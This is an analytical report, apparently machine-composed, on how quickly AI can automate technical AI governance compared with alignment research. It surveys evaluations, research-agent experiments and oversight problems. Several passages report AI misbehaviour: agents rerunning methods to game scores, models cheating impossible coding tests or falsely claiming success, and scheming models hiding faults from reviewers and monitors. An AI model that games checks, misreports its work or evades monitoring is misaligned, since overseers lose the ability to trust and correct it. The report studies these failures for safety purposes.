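# How far technical AI governance work can be automated

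## What technical AI governance is and why it might be automated

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tools that help govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some people in this field test what a new model can do. Others measure the computation used to train it, trace the specialised chips that training runs on, or write standards precise enough for an inspector to tell whether a company meets them. The field lies between two larger ones: alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and the political and legal work of passing laws, negotiating agreements and running agencies.

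Technical AI governance involves research as well as politics, so AI could speed it up as it could alignment research. If an AI system can write and run an alignment experiment, it can probably also write and run a safety test for a regulator.

### The field and its everyday tasks

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of the field. It defines "AI governance" as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and "technical" as whatever belongs to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. According to the paper, technical work can identify problems that need attention, as when someone tracks progress in video generation closely enough to predict a rise in deepfakes. It can also show decision-makers which of their options would work, and give them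 new ones. For example, a robust way to test a model without seeing its internals would let outside auditors do a more thorough job, which would make safety requirements easier to enforce.

Their taxonomy has two axes. The first lists six *capacities*, the things that somebody has to be able to do: assess AI systems, gain access to them and to the relevant data, verify claims about them, secure them against theft and tampering, turn broad goals into concrete requirements (*operationalization*), and monitor the wider AI industry (*ecosystem monitoring*). The second lists four *targets*: data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, and deployment. The taxonomy pairs each of the first four capacities with each target. Verification of computing hardware, for instance, covers proving where a chip is and what it has been computing. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply across all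 four targets. Reuel and colleagues give about a hundred sample research questions, organized by this taxonomy.

Day-to-day work looks more ordinary than the grid suggests. The table gives one task for each kind of work discussed below, loosely matched to the taxonomy.

| Kind of work | An everyday task | Nearest capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Write a test task, run a new model on it many times, read the transcripts | Assessment |
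| Danger thresholds | Decide whether test results put a model above a capability level that calls for stricter safeguards | Assessment |
| Compute accounting | Add up the arithmetic operations in a training run and decide whether discarded runs count | Operationalization |
| Chip tracing | Search trade records for controlled chips that travel through unlikely countries | Ecosystem monitoring |
| Export classification | Read a product's data sheet and find its entry on a control list | Assessment |
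| European standards | Draft a clause on record-keeping and answer a committee's comments on it | Operationalization |
| US draft standards and the EU code of practice | Turn a pile of submissions from companies and other groups into one text | Operationalization |
| Nuclear safeguards | Go through camera footage of a storage hall for unexplained movements of containers | Verification |

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections and monitoring that check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. This report includes them, although they are outside the field of AI, because nuclear inspectors have had to check compliance with an agreement for decades, while verification of AI agreements has hardly begun.

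Technical AI governance differs from alignment research more in purpose than in method. Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer and focus on work that helps people govern AI. But much of their chapter on assessing models could also appear in an alignment research agenda. It covers automated red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), analysis of a model's internal mechanisms, and building small models with a known flaw to see whether a test detects it.

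### The argument for automation

The case that AI will automate this field runs in four steps:

1. The tasks of technical AI governance consist largely of coding, measurement, data analysis and technical writing.
2. AI automates work of that sort wherever it occurs.
3. So AI will take over these tasks about as fast as it takes over alignment research.
4. So the belief that governance resists automation holds, at most, for political work.

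No author appears to have made this argument in full. Its parts can be found in writing on other questions, and one of the few people to rank technical governance against other safety fields reached the opposite conclusion.

*Technical governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some support for the first step. It reports that research roles in the field call for many of the same skills as AI safety research. But it also describes roles that consist of explaining technical ideas to officials, and others close to ordinary bureaucratic work, so a newcomer may spend more time writing and talking than building. Language models write well enough, but technical writing is only part of an adviser's job, and it is unclear whether a senator's staffer would trust a model in that role.

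Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, comes nearest to the second step. He holds that AI labour can play a role like that of human labour in many domains and could, in the limit, replace it across the board. His examples cover much of the table above: designing and running evaluations, helping to write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use), forecasting, monitoring mechanisms on chips, inspection methods that protect privacy, and the design of export controls. He still regards automated alignment research as the most important application. Full replacement also requires that the AI labour be sufficiently trusted, which is a large condition for governance, where the product is often a verdict that other people have to rely on. He leaves open the possibility that AI could become useful for coordination between rival actors at a lower level of capability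 than alignment research demands, which would go against the usual contrast.

The third step depends on treating fields consistently. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, a short forum post, argues for such consistency between alignment research and research on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale). Some people value s-risk research less because aligned AI systems could do it later. The post replies that they should then discount alignment research too, since OpenAI and Anthropic plan to delegate at least part of it to AI. It would be odd to exempt technical governance from the same discount. The post gives easing competitive races between AI companies as an example of work that seems hard to delegate, but this is political work of the kind the fourth step sets aside.

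*Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that the bottlenecks in governing AI are fundamentally technical, so people with technical skills do most good by building tools that measure AI systems and lower the cost of oversight. It gives the example of a single suite of evaluations, which can take METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, months of staff time. The essay is a call for recruits and does not discuss how long they will be needed. But if a shortage of technical work is holding back governance as a whole, automating that work would remove the main obstacle.

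### Two attempts to rank the fields

Two forum posts try to predict which kinds of safety research AI will take over first, and they disagree about evaluations. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated*, a self-described rough post from 2026, scores each field out of five for how easily its results can be verified and for how much AI companies stand to gain by automating it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, gets 5 and 4. Evaluations get 2 and 4, and technical governance gets 3 and 2, which puts both in the lower half of the ranking. The post concludes that these are "safer bets" for someone choosing a career, though it acknowledges that parts of governance, such as tracking compute and hardware, have very clear feedback. In reply to a comment, the writer also concedes that once AI has taken over one field, the others will soon follow, which largely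 supports the third step of the argument.

The forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas, five in safety and five in AI capabilities, from 1 to 10 on seven factors. Only one area, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, clearly belongs to technical governance. It has the highest weighted score of the safety areas, 5.93, while alignment theory has the lowest, 4.04. These scores may understate the gap, because one heavily weighted factor is whether progress depends on labour or on computing power, and alignment theory scores 10 on it because it needs hardly any hardware. Recomputing the average without that factor keeps evaluations in the lead at about 5.2 and lowers alignment theory to about 1.6.

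These numbers deserve little weight individually, because the forecaster spent about a week on the question and blended personal judgements with ratings from three chatbots. The two posts' writers have opposite rankings, but both think it is hard to tell whether an evaluation is any good, and this point seems more solid. In the forecast, evaluations do well because the work is full of short engineering tasks, but they score only 3.62 on the quality of feedback, below interpretability and well below any of the capabilities areas.

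### Where governance might stay slow

A sceptic can grant that AI will write the code and the first drafts and still doubt that governance will move much faster, because much of the time goes to things that faster research cannot replace. A standard has force because the parties to it have agreed. An inspector can demand a company's logs because a law gives her the authority. An analyst cannot analyse data that its owner withholds. The person or body that declares a model safe enough to release has to answer for the verdict if it proves wrong.

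US chip controls give the sceptic a good example. According to 80,000 Hours, the first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips above a certain performance. Within months Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. The chip sold well in China until the US updated its controls in October 2023. Technical expertise was arguably part of the problem, since a better definition in 2022 would have closed the gap in advance. But once the new chip was on sale, an engineer could probably have seen the problem from its data sheet in a day, so a shortage of analysis is unlikely to explain most of the delay that followed. European standards bodies have also run well past their deadlines for the standards that support the EU's AI Act, and drafting is only part of their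 work.

Some of these obstacles are easier for AI to reduce than others. Access to data is partly a research problem. Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of outside access to leading AI systems to worries about intellectual property, privacy, legal uncertainty and safety, and they list methods that might let an auditor examine a system without exposing confidential information. AI could help develop those methods, though a company or a legislature would still have to decide to use them. AI may also make agreement a little easier to reach. Carlsmith imagines AI systems that negotiate, find deals people had missed, or make commitments easier to verify.

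Responsibility looks like the firmest limit on automation, because it does not depend on skill. An official who signs whatever an AI system concludes, with no means of checking it, has handed the judgement to the system. A commenter on *Building technology to drive AI governance* worries about a similar outcome, in which tools create an appearance of accountability and produce fluent explanations unconnected to anything people can govern.

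A fair reply to the sceptic is that alignment research also contains slow human steps. People have to choose which projects get money and computing time, and decide whether the available evidence is enough to trust a new model. Slow human steps in governance therefore count against the third step of the argument only if they take up a larger share of governance than of alignment research.

Whether a step can be automated later also depends on why people still do it. AI may lack the ability, checking its output may take too much work, or the necessary data may be missing. Better models and tools can remove any of these obstacles. But if the step consists of people consenting to something or taking responsibility for it, a better model won't replace them unless people decide to allow it.

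### Five properties that decide the pace

A single field contains very different tasks, so its name is a poor guide to how quickly AI will automate its work. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts tasks by their structure instead. He wrote for a team planning its own alignment research and funding, but nothing in his scheme is specific to alignment. In his view, five properties determine how quickly AI automates a research task: whether people can easily verify the output, whether the task has a clear specification, how fast and tight the feedback is, how much training data exists for that type of work, and how many fields the task requires someone to combine. This report uses these properties to assess all the cases that follow.

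**Cheap checking** needs the most explanation. The checking cost of a task is the human effort needed to establish that an AI system's output is correct, compared with the effort of doing the task by hand. Call that ratio *c*, and let *q* be the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose that the checker catches every error and then redoes the faulty task by hand. The average human time per task, as a share of the time it used to take, is then

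c + (1 − q)

and the speed-up is 1 divided by that sum. Take a ten-hour task that the AI system gets right nine times in ten. If checking takes one hour, people spend two hours per task on average and work five times faster. If checking takes five hours, they spend six, and the gain shrinks to about 1.7. Even a system that never errs cannot deliver more than 1/c for as long as people insist on checking it. AI saves time only when c is smaller than q.

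The least reliable assumption is that the checker catches every error. In governance, a missed error may be a real violation, and some results cannot be checked at all. It is harder to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. A specialist can confirm that a model can complete a dangerous task by reading a transcript in which it does so, but no number of failed attempts shows that it cannot. Reuel and colleagues note that all behavioural tests give only a lower bound on what a model might do, because a failure may come from the model or from a test that did not bring out the ability.

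**Clear specification** means that the person assigning a task can say what would count as completing it. Adding up the operations in a set of logs meets this standard, but deciding whether a model is dangerous does not until someone specifies who would be using it and what other help they would have. Reuel and colleagues find that much of the field is not yet clearly specified. Existing guidance on AI risk often lacks the technical detail needed to check compliance objectively, and it remains unclear whether the computation spent on auxiliary processes should count toward a model's total.

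A broken script gives **fast feedback** by failing within seconds, whereas the effects of a reporting rule take years to appear and are hard to separate from other causes. **Training data** is plentiful for ordinary programming but probably scarce for confirmed cases of chip smuggling and for the reasoning behind a regulator's past verdicts, since much of that never becomes public. Tasks also differ in the **number of fields** they involve. Working out whether a shipment of servers broke the law may require understanding hardware, customs codes, company ownership and the law itself, and a mistake in any of these can make the answer wrong.

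Because the properties tend to occur together, Africa groups research into four categories. Evaluations appear in all four, so when AI will automate them depends on the category. Category A is the execution of well-specified technical work, such as running an existing set of tests on a new model. Category B is open-ended work within a domain, such as designing a new test for a specific tendency like flattering the user. Category C is turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) precisely enough that one could trust a test for it. Category D is strategic judgement, such as weighing varied evidence to decide how far to trust a model.

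Africa gave his own answers in March 2026. He expected AI to do nearly all of category A for most alignment-relevant tasks within 6 to 12 months, and the first six of those months have now passed. For category C he expected AI to help by perhaps a factor of two, with no sudden change within 18 months, and he suspected that category D would be the last to be automated. To show how fast models were improving at open-ended technical work, he cited FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. A computer can mark the answers to those problems, so the rise fits the view that AI progresses faster on work that is easy to check. It is much weaker evidence about category C, for which Africa knew of no good benchmark.

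His scheme also complicates the comparison with alignment research. He places that field's main bottleneck in category C and in strategic judgement, and thinks technical execution no longer holds it back. If so, alignment research has both fast and slow parts, and governance does not have to be fast in every part to keep up with it.

### When only part of the work speeds up

A simple formula shows how much the slow parts matter. Let *p* be the share of total time that goes to steps which AI speeds up, and let *s* be the factor by which it speeds them up. The untouched steps still take 1 − p of the original time, and the others shrink from p to p/s. The overall gain is the old time divided by the new:

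1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program. If AI makes steps that account for 20% of a process's time ten times faster, the whole process takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of its original time, a speedup of 1/0.82, or about 1.22 times. A standard that would have taken 36 months takes about 29.5. Even if AI did those steps instantly, the speedup would be only 1.25 times. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to speed up steps that account for more than 90% of the time, however fast it became.

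The formula assumes that steps happen one after another and that teams don't run a step more often when it becomes cheaper. Both assumptions can fail. A team that can run tests at a tenth of the cost may well run ten times as many, finishing no earlier but with better evidence.

Much of the disagreement about governance may come down to whether p measures calendar time or working hours. Suppose that analysis and drafting for the 36-month standard take up 20% of the calendar time but 80% of the working hours, because the rest of the calendar time goes to consultation periods and waiting for the next meeting. Doing the analysis and drafting ten times faster would then cut the working hours by a factor of about 3.6 and the calendar time by a factor of 1.22. The first figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to train for this career, and the second to someone wondering whether rules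 will keep up with AI.

The same calculation applies to alignment research. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on execution, which AI makes ten times faster, and half on framing the question, which Africa expects AI to make about twice as fast. Her work speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 3.3. The hypothetical standard speeds up about as much when measured in hours of labour, but far less when measured in months.

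## Automated alignment research as the standard of comparison

To assess the claim that AI will automate technical governance as fast as alignment research, we need to know how fast alignment research is being automated. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the speed differs between at least two kinds of task. AI agents find better methods within hours than experienced researchers propose in a working day, provided a computer can score the results. But when the task is to answer an open question, the same AI model does all the engineering and then writes a paper that specialists reject.

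### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The best evidence for fast automation comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them retrain small, freely available language models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Four concern honesty or accuracy: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (knowingly making a false statement under pressure), hallucination (making claims that a source does not support) and concealing uncertainty. Two involve following the wrong instructions: jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and prompt injections, which hide a command in the data that a model is processing. The other four are power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy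 for the goal instead of doing what the user wants), social bias and privacy violations.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others searched in parallel for a remedy for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built from Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules, which barred agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, a separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

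The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the scores on them. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving only the easy benchmarks. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

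For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced misbehaviour in almost every condition of Petri, an open-source tool that simulates adversarial conversations. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Much of the success therefore depends on choosing a varied set of benchmarks, which people did before the search began.

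Most of the agents' ideas were variations on known techniques. For example, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on earlier published work. This is modest research, though much human research is similar.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented all 30 ideas and trained each one three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

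Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could run even one experiment might have noticed the damage to those abilities and reduced it. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas to start with.

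An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting GPUs. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. At those prices, the agents would be worth using even if their methods were somewhat worse than the researcher's.

Human direction did not help much either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that, on problems like these, people do not need to choose the starting point. It does not show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same literature, much of it written by people.

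The benchmarks reduced *c*, the effort of checking discussed in the previous section, almost to zero for each new method. People validated the benchmarks and wrote the rules in advance, so they could let the agents try hundreds of methods without judging each one. Two earlier Anthropic projects used similar arrangements. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

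A smaller test came closer to real model development. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to train, which was somewhat more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, against 72% for the released model, with only about 2,400 training examples. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because its search optimised the same audit that supplied the final score. The search also covered only the ten failures, whereas Anthropic's own training has to deal with whatever else might go wrong.

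### Two questions without a benchmark

Much alignment research has no score to maximise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this type of work using a method they call shadow evaluation. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central research question, then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, to review what it wrote.

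One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when tabular data has shifted away from the kind a model can handle. Only the first is close to alignment. The agents ran on Opus 4.8, as in Chen's main experiment, and each had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired GPU servers that kept crashing and wrote two complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Even so, the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

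The agents' work went wrong after the first few hours. Their initial hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small datasets, often synthetic or hand-picked, and dropped them when results were weak. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, set out to argue that no such detector could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

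The agents did not correct course when criticized. They could consult several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started again with a new approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which was in the agents' instructions.

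An AI system could often identify what was wrong with a paper, but the agent that wrote the paper could not work out what to do instead. Kirgis and colleagues qualify the first finding, because both papers deserved rejection and the AI reviewers may simply reject everything.

A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. The model did find a real-world dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving little for writing.

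This evidence is weak because it covers only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team's software also reset the agent fourteen times in one run, which made it lose accumulated context. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger model, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. But the papers' faults were plain enough that a more generous reviewer would probably have reached the same verdict.

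The two experiments are compatible. Chen's agents could use a score after each attempt to decide whether to continue, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide without one. The standards of comparison also differed, and an idea someone developed in at most eight hours is easier to beat than a paper that took months. Neither experiment tested the arrangement most researchers would probably choose, in which a person checks in every few hours and tells the agent to go back and use better data.

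### How much of the work AI does in practice

Experiments measure what agents can do, which may differ from how much companies use them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

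The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, "leads", the AI system can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close direction. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached one of these two levels. None had reached AL5, at which an AI system would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no person involved.

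Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model that overrates AI contributions would inflate the figure. But if Anthropic used the same method for both readings, a constant bias would also have inflated February's, so the steep rise is more reliable than the 26% figure itself.

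The index does not measure speed either. If the 26% referred to researchers' time, and supervising Claude took no time, that part alone would make the work about 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times faster. AI's help with the rest would add to this speedup by an amount the index does not show.

It also does not separate alignment from other research, but two figures that Anthropic published with it allow a rough comparison. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. If the AI-driven work is included in the total, the AI-driven share of computing was roughly twice as large for safety as for research in general. This is slight evidence against the common expectation that safety research will lag behind. However, one week is a small sample, and computing power is a poor measure of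 safety research that consists mostly of people thinking.

In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies collect this sort of evidence systematically. They note that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. To test this, they recommend comparing AI performance on safety and capabilities tasks and asking staff in both areas how much AI speeds them up. Randomised trials that compare people with AI would be more informative, but they take much more effort.

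Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure how well people still oversee the research by tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, and how many AI-made errors escape review. They recommend reading these measures together. If AI contributed to more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. At the time, they found little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

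### Errors that reviewers would miss

Automation can also look successful because nobody notices the flaws in its output. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They are most concerned about overall safety assessments, which estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective.

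Producing such an assessment involves what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a test on a small model reveals about a much larger one. People cannot train an AI system to do this well just by rewarding the answers they like, because they often like wrong answers.

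Some of these judgements are also unsafe to verify. Testing directly whether a powerful model would cause serious harm means giving it a real opportunity to do so, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, models with deliberately planted flaws and probes of a model's internal activity. Physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, for decades until experiments and a better theory displaced it. In alignment, the observation that refutes a mistaken assessment could be the disaster itself. More reviewing time would not remove this obstacle.

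The second part of the argument concerns errors that many results share. Suppose that ten papers each report a finding that is three times as likely if a model is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would put the odds of safety at 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, that this assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the findings would look reassuring either way. The odds become

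1 / (0.9/3¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 10

or a 9% chance that the model is scheming. A hundred more papers of the same kind would barely change that number. Each paper could be correct within its stated assumptions while the overall assessment was far too confident.

People make these mistakes as well. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those that they miss.
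- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.
- Copies of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Some future results may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

They also cite the companies' own figures for current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

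Nobody can count undetected errors directly, so it is hard to say how serious the problem already is. The rejected papers in Kirgis's study give some reassurance. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the data did not support them, and the lead agent caught all five cases where a subordinate agent misreported a result. But those are only the errors that somebody found. Chen's experiment is a small example of shared blind spots, because Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and reviewed the suspicious records. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. If the model did not recognise some other trick as cheating, the count would omit it.

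### Two remedies and an order of work

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such tasks. The first is generalisation, which means training an agent on a related task that people can score and hoping that the skill transfers. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better test. But the training is limited by the quality of the existing tests, and nobody can confirm that the skill has transferred without a way to judge the new test.

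The other is scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. These methods typically break a hard question into easier parts. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges only the point that would settle their disagreement. Some parts will still require judgements on which experts disagree. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when each is a probability and their errors are correlated.

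Carlsmith answers that AI can automate empirical alignment research first, and that the resulting labour can then improve the means of evaluating everything else. Large numbers of automated researchers could test oversight methods, study how training generalises, make models' internal workings easier to inspect and look for signs of scheming. He grants that the automated researchers might themselves scheme, which complicates this plan.

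Chen's results make the first step look feasible, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. There is much less evidence that the second step is feasible. To test an oversight method, researchers need hard questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or finished research too recent to appear in a model's training data. Such tests could show that a method helps non-experts reach the right verdict, but not that it still works when no expert knows the answer.

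Both sides of the disagreement with Carlsmith want much the same research on oversight and generalisation. They differ more on whether that research will be good enough by the time people hand over the judgements that depend on it.

### What AI automates now

The evidence supports the following profile of alignment work in autumn 2026. The last column gives the most likely reason people are still involved.

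| Kind of alignment work | What AI does now | Why people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, running experiments, searching the literature | Nearly all of it, over several days | Occasional faults in the agents' software |
| Reducing a failure that good benchmarks measure | Proposes, tests and improves methods | Someone has to choose the failure and validate the benchmarks |
| Suggesting hypotheses for an open question | Produces sensible first ideas | Agents discard them too early |
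| Designing decisive experiments and changing course | Criticises weak work but seldom repairs it | Limited ability |
| Defining a new failure and how to measure it | Helps with parts of the work | No existing score to guide the agents |
| Judging whether a model is safe enough | Supplies evidence and drafts | No safe direct test, shared errors, and responsibility for the decision |

The work in the second row may also slow down as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues' five agents could make about 150 scored attempts per failure because each training run took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days. If one attempt took two days, the agents would complete five attempts in the time they had.

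A governance task keeps pace with alignment research if AI automates it as fast as the alignment work it most resembles. Running an existing safety test is most like the work in the first row, where people now do very little. A regulator's decision about whether the result is acceptable is closest to the work in the last row, which AI is automating slowly in alignment research.

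## Building and running model evaluations

Running an existing test is only one step of an evaluation, and by now probably the cheapest. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and somebody has to build it before anybody can run it. Suppose that a government institute wants to know whether a new model, working as an agent in a hospital, would switch off the software that monitors it. The institute's engineers would go through nine steps:

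1. Describe the danger: who or what could cause harm, and by what route (the threat model).
2. Write tasks that would reveal it.
3. Build an environment in which the model can act, such as a simulated hospital computer system.
4. Find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's full ability or its worst behaviour (elicitation).
5. Run the model many times.
6. Read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did.
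7. Score them.
8. Look for errors in the tasks and the scoring.
9. Report the result.

AI already does most of the work in the middle steps of an evaluation, from building the environment to a first round of scoring. People still choose which danger to test for, direct the task-writing and check whether the scores are valid.

### Choosing a danger and writing the tasks

Building a threat model is largely a matter of deciding what to leave out. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It assumes an attacker who has a general scientific education but no specialist training or laboratory, and who can question the model repeatedly through its public interface. It divides the attacker's route into three stages: finding hazardous knowledge, wearing down the model's refusals, and getting usable instructions. It leaves out agents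 that work alone for long periods. Another team could reasonably make different choices, and an AI system making them would have no score to optimise.

AI is more useful for mapping what a system could reach. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's source code and identifies which files, passwords and outside services its tools can access. For example, it could catch a weather tool that also sends a credentials file to an outside server. On 24 agents that people had annotated by hand, the program identified these properties with an F1 score of 98.3%, a measure that combines the share of findings that are right (precision) with the share of right answers found (recall). It relies mostly on conventional program analysis and uses a language model to infer what the code is for. It found hundreds of risky paths in 43 real agents, and somebody still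 has to decide which of them to test.

Agents can also write the tasks themselves, but without help they make them too easy. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI research agents. It had to supply ten working tasks, each with instructions, files, a reference solution and grading criteria. Two models then attempted the tasks, and a reviewing model criticised the benchmark, including on whether it measured what it claimed to. Muse Spark used the scores and criticism to revise its work over ten rounds.

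When the agent chose the subject of a benchmark itself, Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in building it, scored 98 out of 100. Human direction made the tasks harder when it was detailed. One benchmark tested whether models can judge if authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from a one-sentence brief and 65.9 on the version built from a full specification and a curated set of sources. The effect was smaller for a benchmark about recognising dead-end research ideas, where the scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

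A person could also rescue a stalled run. After three practical instructions, including one to give the solver a job lasting several hours, Muse Spark's own score fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in a copy of the run that continued without help.

These experiments are small, with ten tasks per benchmark, one attempt at each task and a single run without human direction. A benchmark may also seem hard only because it is broken. The reviewing model caught some real faults, including answers leaked into the solver's files and a cited book chapter that was actually a saved copy of a university homepage. The run without human direction met all five of the reviewer's criteria only in its fourth round.

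Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSciBench*, used a similar loop to have Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol write data-analysis tasks in three sciences. In the two fields that allowed a direct comparison, ten models scored on average 22.4 and 25.5 points lower on Opus's tasks than on human-written benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also had the tasks rated from 1 to 5 for verifiability, meaning that the question has one unambiguous answer that someone could check from the files provided:

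| Field | Human-written tasks | Tasks by Opus 4.8 | Tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 2.43 | 3.08 | 4.08 |
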